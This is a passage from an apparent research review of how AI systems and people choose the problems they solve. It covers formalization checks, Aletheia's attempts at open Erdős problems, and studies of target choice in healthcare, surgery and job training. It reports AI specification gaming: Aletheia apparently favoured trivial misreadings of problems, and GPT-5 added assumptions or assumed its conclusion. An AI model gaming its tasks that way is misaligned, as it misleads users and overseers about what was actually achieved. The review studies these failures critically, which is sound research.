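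The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newest models, though an expert had confirmed about 96 per cent of a sample of the older agent's translations that both original judges accepted. Even so, inability to translate explains much less at this level than it did a year earlier. The models were asked only to translate, so the test doesn't show what they do when a faithful statement is too hard to prove.

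### Testing what a statement implies

Judges make mistakes, so some researchers look for signs of unfaithfulness that Lean can check. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose comparing what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what we would expect from the English version.

1. Make deliberately wrong versions of the English statement, for example by dropping a condition.
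2. Ask a language model for test statements, called probes, that should separate the original from the wrong versions.
3. Translate the probes into Lean and discard any that it rejects.
4. Check, with a limit of 30 seconds each, whether the candidate formalization implies each probe and whether each probe implies the candidate.
5. Compare the results with the expected pattern, and accept the candidate, reject it, or send it to a person.

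Suppose the original statement is "everyone who missed an appointment got a call". Probe 1 is "if Ana missed an appointment, she got a call". Probe 2 is "everyone who missed an appointment got a call from a nurse".

| Formal statement | Does it imply probe 1? | Does probe 2 imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who missed an appointment got a call (faithful) | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone who missed two appointments got a call (too weak) | No | Yes |
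| Everyone got a call (too strong) | Yes | No |

Checking only what a candidate implies would miss the version that is too strong, because it implies everything the original does.

On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method caught 89.6 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, compared with 63.3 per cent for a language-model judge. It wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of the faithful pairs. The method can't detect differences in convention that don't affect what anyone can prove. Its probes also need faithful translations.

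The method also has a logical problem when the statements are already theorems. In ordinary logic, any statement implies every theorem, because a proof of the theorem can ignore the starting statement. If the original and a faulty translation are both provable, each implies the other even when they are about different things. The method therefore depends partly on the prover failing to prove the probes on their own within the time limit, and a stronger prover could make the pattern less clear. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues guard against this problem by requiring each proof to use the statement it starts from.

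### Proving two different answers

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, use a simpler test for problems with exactly one answer. They formalize the problem with a gap for the answer, try several candidates, and use a prover to search for a valid proof. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong.

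In one example, the problem is to find how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets 4. The answer is 3. A formalizer dropped the condition that each child gets 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted a proof for 3, but it also accepted one for 6, which exposed the missing condition. It accepted no proof for 5, so trying only 3 and 5 would not have exposed the error.

The test flagged 1.8 per cent of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol formalized. For three smaller open formalizers, it flagged 6.1 per cent of statements over all the runs. These are minimum error rates, because a wrong statement may still allow only one answer, and the prover may miss a second one. Two language models reviewed the 225 flagged statements from the open formalizers, and both at first called 17 of them faithful. Both changed their verdict on all 17 when they were told that two answers had passed.

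Leaving the answer open gives the prover another way to succeed without solving the problem. A prover asked to find all real numbers whose square is 4 can answer "the set of real numbers whose square is 4", and Lean will accept it. Lin and colleagues block this by letting the prover propose new answers only when they are whole numbers or decimals.

### Language models as judges

Neither test covers every kind of statement, so researchers still rely heavily on judges. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), eight models compared 460 formal statements with their sources and marked which parts matched and which didn't. When GPT-6 Astra's markings were used to classify each statement as faithful or unfaithful, its balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, was 93.1 per cent. But it found every defect in only 34.3 per cent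 of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more defects. A system that used its markings to repair a statement could therefore fix one defect and leave another.

Judges also need to know what the original author meant. One statement in an algebra textbook covers vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, because of a convention set out earlier in the book. The formal version in an expert-made benchmark covered only the complex numbers, and reviewers later corrected it.

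Feng and colleagues tested this by withholding the surrounding text from 85 statements, which made it impossible to tell whether the formal version was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was impossible to tell only 28.2 per cent of the time. When it had the context, it judged 52 of the 85 statements correctly under either reading, but without the context it gave a definite verdict on those 52 every time. A judge can miss flaws in the formal statements of real open problems in the same way if the relevant convention appears only in an old paper.

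## A deployed system: AI answers to open Erdős problems

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the problems and usually know the answers. Open problems in mathematics have no known answers to check against, and sometimes it isn't clear what the question was. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In early 2026 the site listed 1,179, of which 483 had solutions.

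### Aletheia's run in December 2025

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. "Open" is a loose label there, meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

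Aletheia has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini models. One writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another checks it, and a third revises it. They repeat this until the checker approves a solution or the attempts run out. Human mathematicians then graded the approved solutions.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted, 2–9 December 2025 | 700 |
| Answers the checker thought might be correct | 212 |
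| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The graders set 12 answers aside as ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 they could grade, 137 had fundamental errors, so the checker had wrongly approved about two-thirds of them. Another 50 were valid proofs, but they relied on readings of the problems that Erdős hadn't intended, and those readings often made the problems trivial.

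Even the 13 successes were modest. For five, Aletheia found a published solution. For another four, it worked out a solution that somebody had already published. Only four solutions were new, and the team's experts thought none of these would make a research paper by itself.

When a problem's wording allowed two readings, Aletheia had to choose one to answer, so it was both the planner that chose the framing and the solver.

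### Why so many answers missed the question

Feng and colleagues trace most of the 50 to ambiguous notation and definitions. Bloom's site sets out its conventions, but the team hadn't given them to Aletheia, which often misinterpreted technical terms with more than one valid meaning. "Convolution", for instance, can mean two different ways of combining sequences. In other cases, the website or Erdős had miscopied or left out a detail in the problem statement that kept it from being too easy.

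Missing conventions explain why Aletheia misread problems, but not why the misread versions were so often easy to solve. Someone guessing between two meanings should sometimes pick the harder one. In a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues write that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on whichever wrong reading is the easiest to solve, although a human expert would see at once that nobody intended it. They compare this to "specification gaming", in which an AI system follows its instructions literally without achieving their purpose.

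This comes close to describing a planner that picks the most solvable framing. But it is a general observation that Feng and colleagues don't support with a count of the readings Aletheia considered. A model with no preference for easy readings would give the same impression to people who mostly see answers that passed a checker. For 488 of the 700 problems, Aletheia produced nothing its checker approved, so an easy reading wasn't always available.

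### Filtering without a preference

Suppose Aletheia accidentally misreads 20 per cent of problems. Misread problems tend to be easier, so suppose 30 per cent of attempts at them produce a valid proof, compared with 2 per cent of attempts at correctly read problems. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Reading | Attempts | Chance of a valid proof | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 140 | 30% | 42 |
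| Faithful | 560 | 2% | about 11 |

Misreadings make up 79 per cent of the valid proofs in this example, even though four in five attempts were faithful. The real share is also 79 per cent (50 of 63).

In general, the odds that a valid proof rests on a misreading equal the odds that an attempt does, multiplied by how many times more often misread attempts succeed than other attempts. In the example, that is ¼ × 15, or 3.75 to 1. The observed odds are 50 to 13, or about 3.85 to 1.

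Many other combinations would fit the totals equally well. If Aletheia misread half the problems, the misread attempts would need to succeed only about four times as often as the faithful ones. If it misread 5 per cent, they would need to succeed about 73 times as often. We therefore can't infer from the totals how often Aletheia misread a problem, let alone why.

There is separate evidence that filtering can have this effect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. An audit of 100 statements from the library found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. So the errors went in several directions before any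 selection. But when the maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that AI provers find across the library, they mainly discover faulty statements. A preference for easy readings can't be the cause, because the provers can't choose how a statement reads.

That doesn't rule out a preference in Aletheia, which worked from English and could choose between readings. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how Aletheia read the problems it failed to solve as well as those it solved. Experts could mark the easier reading of each ambiguous problem, then check which reading Aletheia used in its first drafts, before its checker had seen them. If filtering is the whole explanation, only the approved answers should lean towards the easier readings. It would also help to know whether Aletheia changed its reading after a failed attempt, as GPT-5 seems to have done when it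 added assumptions to its formal statements.

Even if first drafts favour easier readings, the model might just be taking a term in its most common sense, which might happen to be the easiest. A controlled experiment could test this with pairs of problems that contain the same ambiguous term, with other details changed so that a different reading is easier in each. If the model's reading changed with the difficulty, that would be good evidence that it prefers easier readings.

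The fix depends on the cause. Training might reduce a model's preference for easy readings. But filtering would still favour accidental misreadings even if the model had no such preference, so someone would still have to check which question each accepted answer addressed.

### Erdős 75 and Erdős 124

Sometimes Aletheia read the published statement correctly, but the statement was wrong. Erdős 75 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the fewest colours needed to paint its points so that joined points have different colours. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite pieces are sparsely connected. This means that for any positive ε, every large enough finite piece with *n* points must contain more than *n*^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

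Aletheia answered that such a graph exists, using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite pieces need very few colours. If a piece with *n* points needs *k* colours, some colour must cover at least *n*/*k* points, and no lines join points of the same colour. In the graph Aletheia chose, *k* grows no faster than log log *n*, so *n*/*k* eventually exceeds *n*^(1−ε).

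The proof was correct and the problem wasn't trivial. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had meant to ask something else. Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his question. He stated it correctly in two other papers.

Feng and colleagues point out that a stronger version of the problem was listed without the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. Another Google model had solved that version as listed, but its graph has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is always more than ℵ₁, so it doesn't answer the intended question. As in the earlier example of the hospital's new members, dropping a requirement allowed extra solutions.

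Something similar had already happened with Erdős 124. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, to prove the version in the Formal Conjectures library. That version mistakenly included an extra assumption, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof didn't need it. The more serious flaw was in the problem's formulation. Feng and colleagues say this flaw was easier to notice than the one in Erdős 75, because the solution followed trivially from published work. Such an easy solution can alert people to a faulty statement, but Erdős 75 had no such warning sign.

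### How wrong answers improved the questions

An unintended proof can be useful because it reveals a statement that needs fixing. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised wording for the problems behind their 50 unintended answers. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 faulty statements and report what they learn to the original sources, so Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on his site. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős 978 revealed that the original question needed several conditions its wording left out.

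Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe repairs of this kind in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They ran a Google DeepMind agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in the library. Two of the problems, Erdős 125 and part of Erdős 741, used the word "density" without saying which kind. Density measures what share of the whole numbers up to *N* belong to a set as *N* grows. If the share settles at one value, that value is the *natural density*. If it keeps rising and falling, the *lower density* and *upper density* are its long-run low and high points.

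The agent first found proofs with "density" meaning natural density. The wording was then corrected to lower density for Erdős 125 and upper density for the part of Erdős 741 in question, and the agent solved those versions too.

The agent also worked on a problem, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, that asks whether two families of functions are the same. It solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version. The researchers wrote a formal statement about it, and the agent proved that the counterexample was correct.

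Vague wording doesn't always prevent a real solution. When Kevin Barreto announced an Aristotle proof of Erdős 728 in January 2026, the problem was vaguely worded and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. Two days later, Aristotle produced another proof, based on an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls Erdős 728 the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own, with no earlier human solution found.

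All this takes expert time. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest stage was checking whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. Formal proof doesn't help with either question. Green could also explain what he had meant, but Erdős died in 1996 and can't be asked.

### Later counts

No later study seems to have repeated Aletheia's count of intended and unintended answers on the same scale. The nearest comparison is a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that reassesses the nine formal statements, from seven problems, that AlphaProof Nexus solved.

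| Erdős problem | What the agent settled | Status of the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The problem | Solved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, by disproving it, which is a stronger result | Solved |
| 741 | Both parts, with "density" in the first part read as upper density | Listed as solved, but one reading is still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

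The answer to the first part of Erdős 741 depends on which kind of density is meant. The agent disproved the statement for natural density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version remains open.

None of the nine results was an empty answer like Aletheia's 50, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. Tsoukalas and colleagues checked each formal statement against the original problem before counting a result, so the nine exclude the unintended proofs that led to corrections.

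Aletheia did better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. Feng and colleagues ran it twice with newer models, getting 12 answers. Experts judged nine correct, though they disagreed about one of the nine. They judged only one answer to be a misinterpretation of the problem. The other run answered that problem correctly, so the wording can be understood.

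Clearer problems may explain part of the improvement, since each author already had a solution and knew exactly what the question was. A stronger solver would help even if it misread problems just as often. In the filtering example, raising the success rate of faithful attempts from 2 to 30 per cent cuts the share of misreadings among valid proofs from 79 to 20 per cent. Harder problems raise that share. If faithful attempts succeeded only once in 500, it would be 97 per cent.

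### Fixing the statement in advance

AI systems now solve much harder problems than those in Aletheia's run. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). On 6 October, the company released results on 372 open problems across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these results are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Settling a special case also means answering an easier version of the problem, but this doesn't mislead readers if the result is labelled accurately.

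The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so filtering could easily favour those whose statements were too weak. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no count of unintended answers.

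Some statements are short enough to check easily. One of the October results proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for manipulation.

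A safer approach is to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Formal Conjectures already contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, when an AI-discovered counterexample appeared in July 2026. Mathematicians could therefore check the counterexample against wording that nobody had written to fit it. OpenAI likewise used the library's statement, with only technical changes, for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The official prize problem offers four alternative statements, and OpenAI's proof establishes two. The solver could choose which to prove, but only from statements the problem's author had set in advance.

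Adamczewski and Bloom built a test on this principle. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. If a problem was unclear, he picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This is the reverse of choosing by predicted success. The 65 problems became 68 formal conjectures. Fifty of these statements came from Formal Conjectures. The researchers produced the other 18 with an automatic translation system, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

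An AI system can prove or disprove a conjecture but can't alter it. A program called Comparator compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepts it only if the statement and every definition behind it are identical. It also rejects extra assumptions, so a proof that assumes its conclusion, as GPT-5 did in the laboratory, would fail.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the conjectures had been solved, with or without AI, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

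Bloom's review makes it much less likely that these solutions answer the wrong question, though the audit of Formal Conjectures shows that reviewed statements can still contain errors. The format also excludes open problems in areas that Lean's mathematics library doesn't yet cover well, because each problem has to be stated using that library and perhaps a few short definitions.

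## Field studies of data scientists, surgeons, job programmes and researchers

Field studies can show what planners choose when they have to work with budgets, deadlines and existing data, and sometimes how those choices affect people. But researchers can't rerun a real project with a different target, so they often have to infer why the planners chose the one they did.

### Fifteen data scientists and their targets

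For *Measurement as Bricolage*, researchers interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight from education and seven from healthcare. Each described a past project and then reasoned about a hypothetical one. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making something out of the materials at hand. The interviewees worked in much the same way. They tried a target on the data they had, looked at the results, and then adjusted or replaced the target.

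They balanced five criteria, and validity often gave way to one of the other four.

| Criterion | What it asks | A case where it competed with validity |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the intended concept? | – |
| Predictive performance | How well do predictions match outcomes? | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems |
| Resource requirements | What does the target cost to build and maintain? | Using existing test scores to spare pupils more tests |
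| Portability | Will it work in other places? | Using coarse health records so that a model could run in many veterinary clinics |
| Simplicity | Can people explain and maintain it? | Dropping a measure of student engagement that colleagues distrusted |

Validity is close to what we have called faithfulness, and predictive performance is what a planner tries to forecast when it estimates predicted success.

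The interviewees were often flexible about validity, especially when they thought little was at stake, but several were stricter about performance. One education researcher decided whether to go ahead with a project by checking whether the model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. AU-ROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The study's explanation is that performance comes as a single number, which resembles the explanation given earlier for performance bias among students.

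A cut-off restricts a planner less than a ranking does, because the planner can still choose the most faithful of the targets that pass. But a cut-off of 0.7 removes a faithful target that scores 0.69 before anyone compares it with a poor one that scores 0.71.

The clearest example of choosing a target for its predictability came from a healthcare researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes. The researcher began with a heart condition, found it "quite hard to predict", and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was closely related to some of the biological measurements the model took as inputs, so good performance might not have meant that the model had found a real predictive signal. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, and said the problem would matter more in a clinic. That aim makes the switch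 less of a problem than it first seems, but a target that partly repeats the inputs still isn't a very demanding test of a method.

Other interviewees chose validity over predictive success. One team built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. Then a team member noticed that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, but the clinic would use the model on everybody. The team could not find a way round this and abandoned the project, despite strong support for it. A data scientist on the team later learned of a statistical method designed for this kind of data, so a team with different training might have saved the project.

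In another case, a company that scored school essays from one to six found that its most accurate model never gave a six. Some students were rewriting an essay 30 or more times to try to get a perfect score. The company changed how it measured the model's performance so that students would have some chance of getting a six.

The study uses the term *standard erosion* for when people lower their standards a little with each new version of a target. It found signs of this in several projects, where people accepted less validity to gain performance or simplicity. It suggests that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they begin, which would still let them change the target later.

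With 15 interviewees drawn from the researchers' professional networks, the study can't show how common any of these choices are. The interviewees were also explaining their own past decisions, and even a sincere account may leave out part of the reason for choosing a target. In the student experiment described earlier, people whose choices leaned towards easy targets still reported giving relevance about the same weight as everyone else did.

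### Car loans and a credit score of 500

Passi and Barocas could follow a target as it changed. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American internet company, whose name they changed. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

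| How the team stated the problem | What got in the way |
|---|---|
| Find good leads | Staff disagreed about what "good" meant |
| Match each lead to the dealer most likely to finance it | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| Predict the range of each lead's credit score | Suppliers used ranges that overlapped |
| Predict whether the score is above 500 | The models barely beat a coin flip on scores near 500 |

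The team switched from predicting dealers' decisions to predicting credit scores, which were further from what it wanted to know, because the company had credit scores for about 10 per cent of its leads and very little data on dealers' decisions. Predicted success doesn't explain the switch, since the company's analysts had already found credit scores hard to predict with traditional statistics, though they hoped that machine learning would do better. This is an example of the streetlight effect, but no planner ranked the targets by how well a model would predict them.

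The 500 threshold came from market research and industry lore, which held that people above it were much more likely to get a loan. It also made the data easier to handle, since the team no longer had to reconcile most of the overlapping ranges. The range from 476 to 525 remained a problem because it contained people on both sides of the threshold. Free data on income and housing by postal area didn't help. The team considered buying better data but couldn't tell whether it would be useful before paying for it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

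So the company stopped changing the target when it couldn't think of another formulation that its data would support, before it had found one that a model could predict. By then, though, the working definition had affected how people thought about the goal. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to tell one low credit score from another, not how hard it was to say what makes a good lead.

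It's unclear whether the second target was worse. Matching might have let almost any applicant reach a dealer, whereas the credit-score approach might have excluded people with scores below 500, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would also have copied dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. Passi and Barocas argue that the better choice depends on whether one cares more about giving applicants opportunities or correcting existing bias. The company's staff didn't explicitly debate the ethics of either target. Nobody could tell which target was more faithful to the company's own goal, because the company finished neither model.

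### Why the hospital algorithm predicted cost

In the real case behind the hospital example, a software manufacturer, not the hospital, chose to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For its care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

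At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet the algorithm did well at its stated task of predicting costs for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care, as reasons for this gap.

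To measure how much the gap in health mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase is an estimate of the gap and does not come from a model with a different target.

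In a separate test of other targets, they trained three new models on the same kind of data. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
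| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the others did nearly as well. The choice of target made a much larger difference to who was in the group, and changing it nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The table gives no clear sign that total cost was the easiest target to predict. The avoidable-cost model captured 21.5 per cent of its own target, whereas the total-cost model captured 16.5 per cent of its own. These figures aren't a strict comparison of difficulty, because avoidable costs may be concentrated in fewer patients. But they don't suggest that a manufacturer comparing the three targets would have had to choose total cost to get a good score.

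The published record supports several other plausible reasons for choosing cost. Insurance claims already contain well-measured costs. The programme was partly meant to save money, so high-cost patients were a sensible group to look for. Predicting cost was also common in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues don't report the manufacturer's own account of its decision or the targets it considered, so the record doesn't show that the manufacturer chose cost because a model could predict it well.

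A better target seems to have been available. When Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, it confirmed them in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The manufacturer evidently had the data it needed to measure health, so a lack of data can't fully explain the original choice of target, though it may in the case of the car loans.

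Doctors who reviewed the scores didn't make up for the choice of target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been about 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health. A reviewer can choose only among the patients the model flags, and may not know which patients it leaves out.

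Chronic illness is only a proxy for how much a patient would gain from the programme. The study gives strong evidence that predicting cost understated how ill Black patients were, but it didn't test which prediction target would have done the most good.

### Surgeons with published death rates

In other fields, people choose which cases to take on, and someone else publishes their success rates. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more about their condition than the database contains. Surgeons can therefore improve their rates by turning away patients who are sicker than the data indicate.

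Suppose a surgeon has 100 possible patients, and the adjustment doesn't capture the differences in their risk. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 2 per cent chance of dying with surgery. Twenty are sicker and have a 10 per cent chance of dying with surgery, or 20 per cent without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average. If the surgeon refuses ten of the sicker ones, the published death rate falls from 3.6 to 2.9 per cent, but the average number of deaths among all 100 rises to 4.6.

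Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They judged how ill patients had been by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year.

After report cards were introduced, the average illness of bypass patients fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away because they arrive as emergencies. Heart-attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1 per cent, but all the increase was among the healthier patients.

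The effect on patients looks quite different depending on whom one counts.

| Group | Estimated change in the year after admission |
|---|---|
| Patients who had a bypass | Deaths fell by about 1 percentage point |
| All heart-attack patients | Deaths rose by 0.45 points, at best borderline significant |
| Healthier heart-attack patients | Readmissions for heart failure fell by about 0.2 points |
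| Sicker heart-attack patients | Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points, from a base of 9.4 per cent |

Earlier studies followed only patients who had surgery, and concluded that the report cards had greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that improvement with their own data but attribute it to the shift towards healthier patients. They conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

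Sicker patients did become more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The data cover only the first few years, so they can't show whether hospitals later improved or weaker surgeons left. When the comparison is limited to three nearby states, the spending estimates are no longer statistically significant, but the finding of worse outcomes for sicker patients remains.

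Surveys give some direct evidence of motive, but they conflict. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions.

California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so refusing to operate on a heart-attack patient didn't remove that patient from the figures. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgery in those states shifted towards healthier patients. This would be encouraging if the design explained it, but doctors may have ignored these report cards because they relied on less detailed data and similar federal ones had existed for years.

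### Job programmes and the easiest trainees

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the US government paid for training for poor and unemployed people through more than 600 local centres. A centre could earn a bonus if enough trainees had jobs and good wages when they left or 13 weeks later. In some states the bonus could add 20 to 30 per cent to a centre's budget.

These measures counted what trainees earned rather than how much the training had added. Suppose one applicant would earn $20,000 without training and $20,500 with it, while another would earn $5,000 without it and $8,000 with it. The first helps the centre reach its target, but the second gains six times as much. Choosing the first is *cream skimming*, which *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) defines as selecting people who help to meet short-term targets instead of those who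 would benefit most in the long run.

To find out whether this would do much harm, Heckman and colleagues used a large experiment at 16 of the centres that randomly gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and kept others out for 18 months. Such an experiment measures the average gain for a group but not the gain for any one person, so they also assumed that the people who earned most with training would also have earned most without it. They could then compare the two groups at each level of earnings.

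Among women, the estimated gain was zero for the lowest-earning fifth, who earned nothing with or without the programme. It was roughly constant at about $800 over 18 months between the 20th and 90th percentiles, and rose in the top tenth. Men's gains were less regular but also showed no steep rise or fall. If training costs about the same for everyone, a centre that chose people with better job prospects would therefore lose little of the programme's total benefit and might increase it slightly.

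The later paper *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) also compared the average gains of 43 groups of applicants, defined by characteristics such as education, race and time since their last job. This comparison didn't require the extra assumption. It again found little evidence that cream skimming reduced the programme's gains. The short-term measures didn't predict long-term gains, and in some cases higher scores went with lower gains. One possible reason is that good training leads some people to get more education, such as college, which lowers their earnings for a while and may make the training look like a failure 13 weeks later.

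In the notation used earlier, this is close to *r* = 0, where selection does little harm on average. The law also required centres to serve the people "most in need", and a centre could fail to do so without reducing the total gain in earnings.

The evidence on how much cream skimming centres did is mixed. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) summarise research finding that agencies chose whom to enrol and when to count them as finished in ways consistent with raising their measured performance. But at one centre that kept records of everyone who applied over two years, case workers preferred the *least* employable applicants. People who choose this work may want to help those who need it most, and the bonuses went to the centre's budget, not to the staff.

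### From choosing cases to choosing framings

Surgeons and training centres choose which cases to take, whereas an AI planner chooses how to frame a problem. New York's health department defined a successful operation, and surgeons didn't change that definition by turning away sick patients. The healthier patients they accepted still received a real bypass, but a planner that picks the wrong framing may produce nothing of use to anyone. The size of the effect among surgeons is therefore weak evidence of its size among AI planners.

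But a planner can make the same selection when it defines a task, as in the earlier example of a hospital model that covers only patients with full records.

Dranove and colleagues found the harm by following all heart-attack patients, including those who never had surgery. Evaluating a planner the same way would mean keeping the original list of problems and checking how many of them anyone solved, rather than counting successes among the tasks the planner chose to set. However, the job-training results suggest that a planner could clearly favour easy tasks without losing much benefit.

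### Scientists who adopt AI

Scientists often choose their own questions, and may drift towards those their tools can handle. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods. The model was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.875 against experts' labels.

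| Outcome | Difference associated with using AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Time taken to become a project leader | 1.37 years less |
| Range of topics studied collectively | 4.63% smaller |
| Scientists' engagement with one another's work | 22% lower |

The proposed cause is that research using AI moves towards areas with the most data. Individual scientists benefit because they can publish more, but the field as a whole studies a narrower range of topics. This resembles the gem-hunting game and the genetics research described earlier, though in those cases an early finding, rather than a new tool, drew people in.

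The figures for individual scientists are the hardest to interpret. Scientists who adopt AI may already have had more funding, larger teams or more ambition, so we can't conclude that AI tripled their output. This objection applies less to the narrowing of topics, which isn't a measure of individual success, but the narrowing could still have other causes. For example, AI may have spread first in fields that were already concentrating on a few large datasets. The narrowing is also under 5 per cent, which is small compared with the differences in output.

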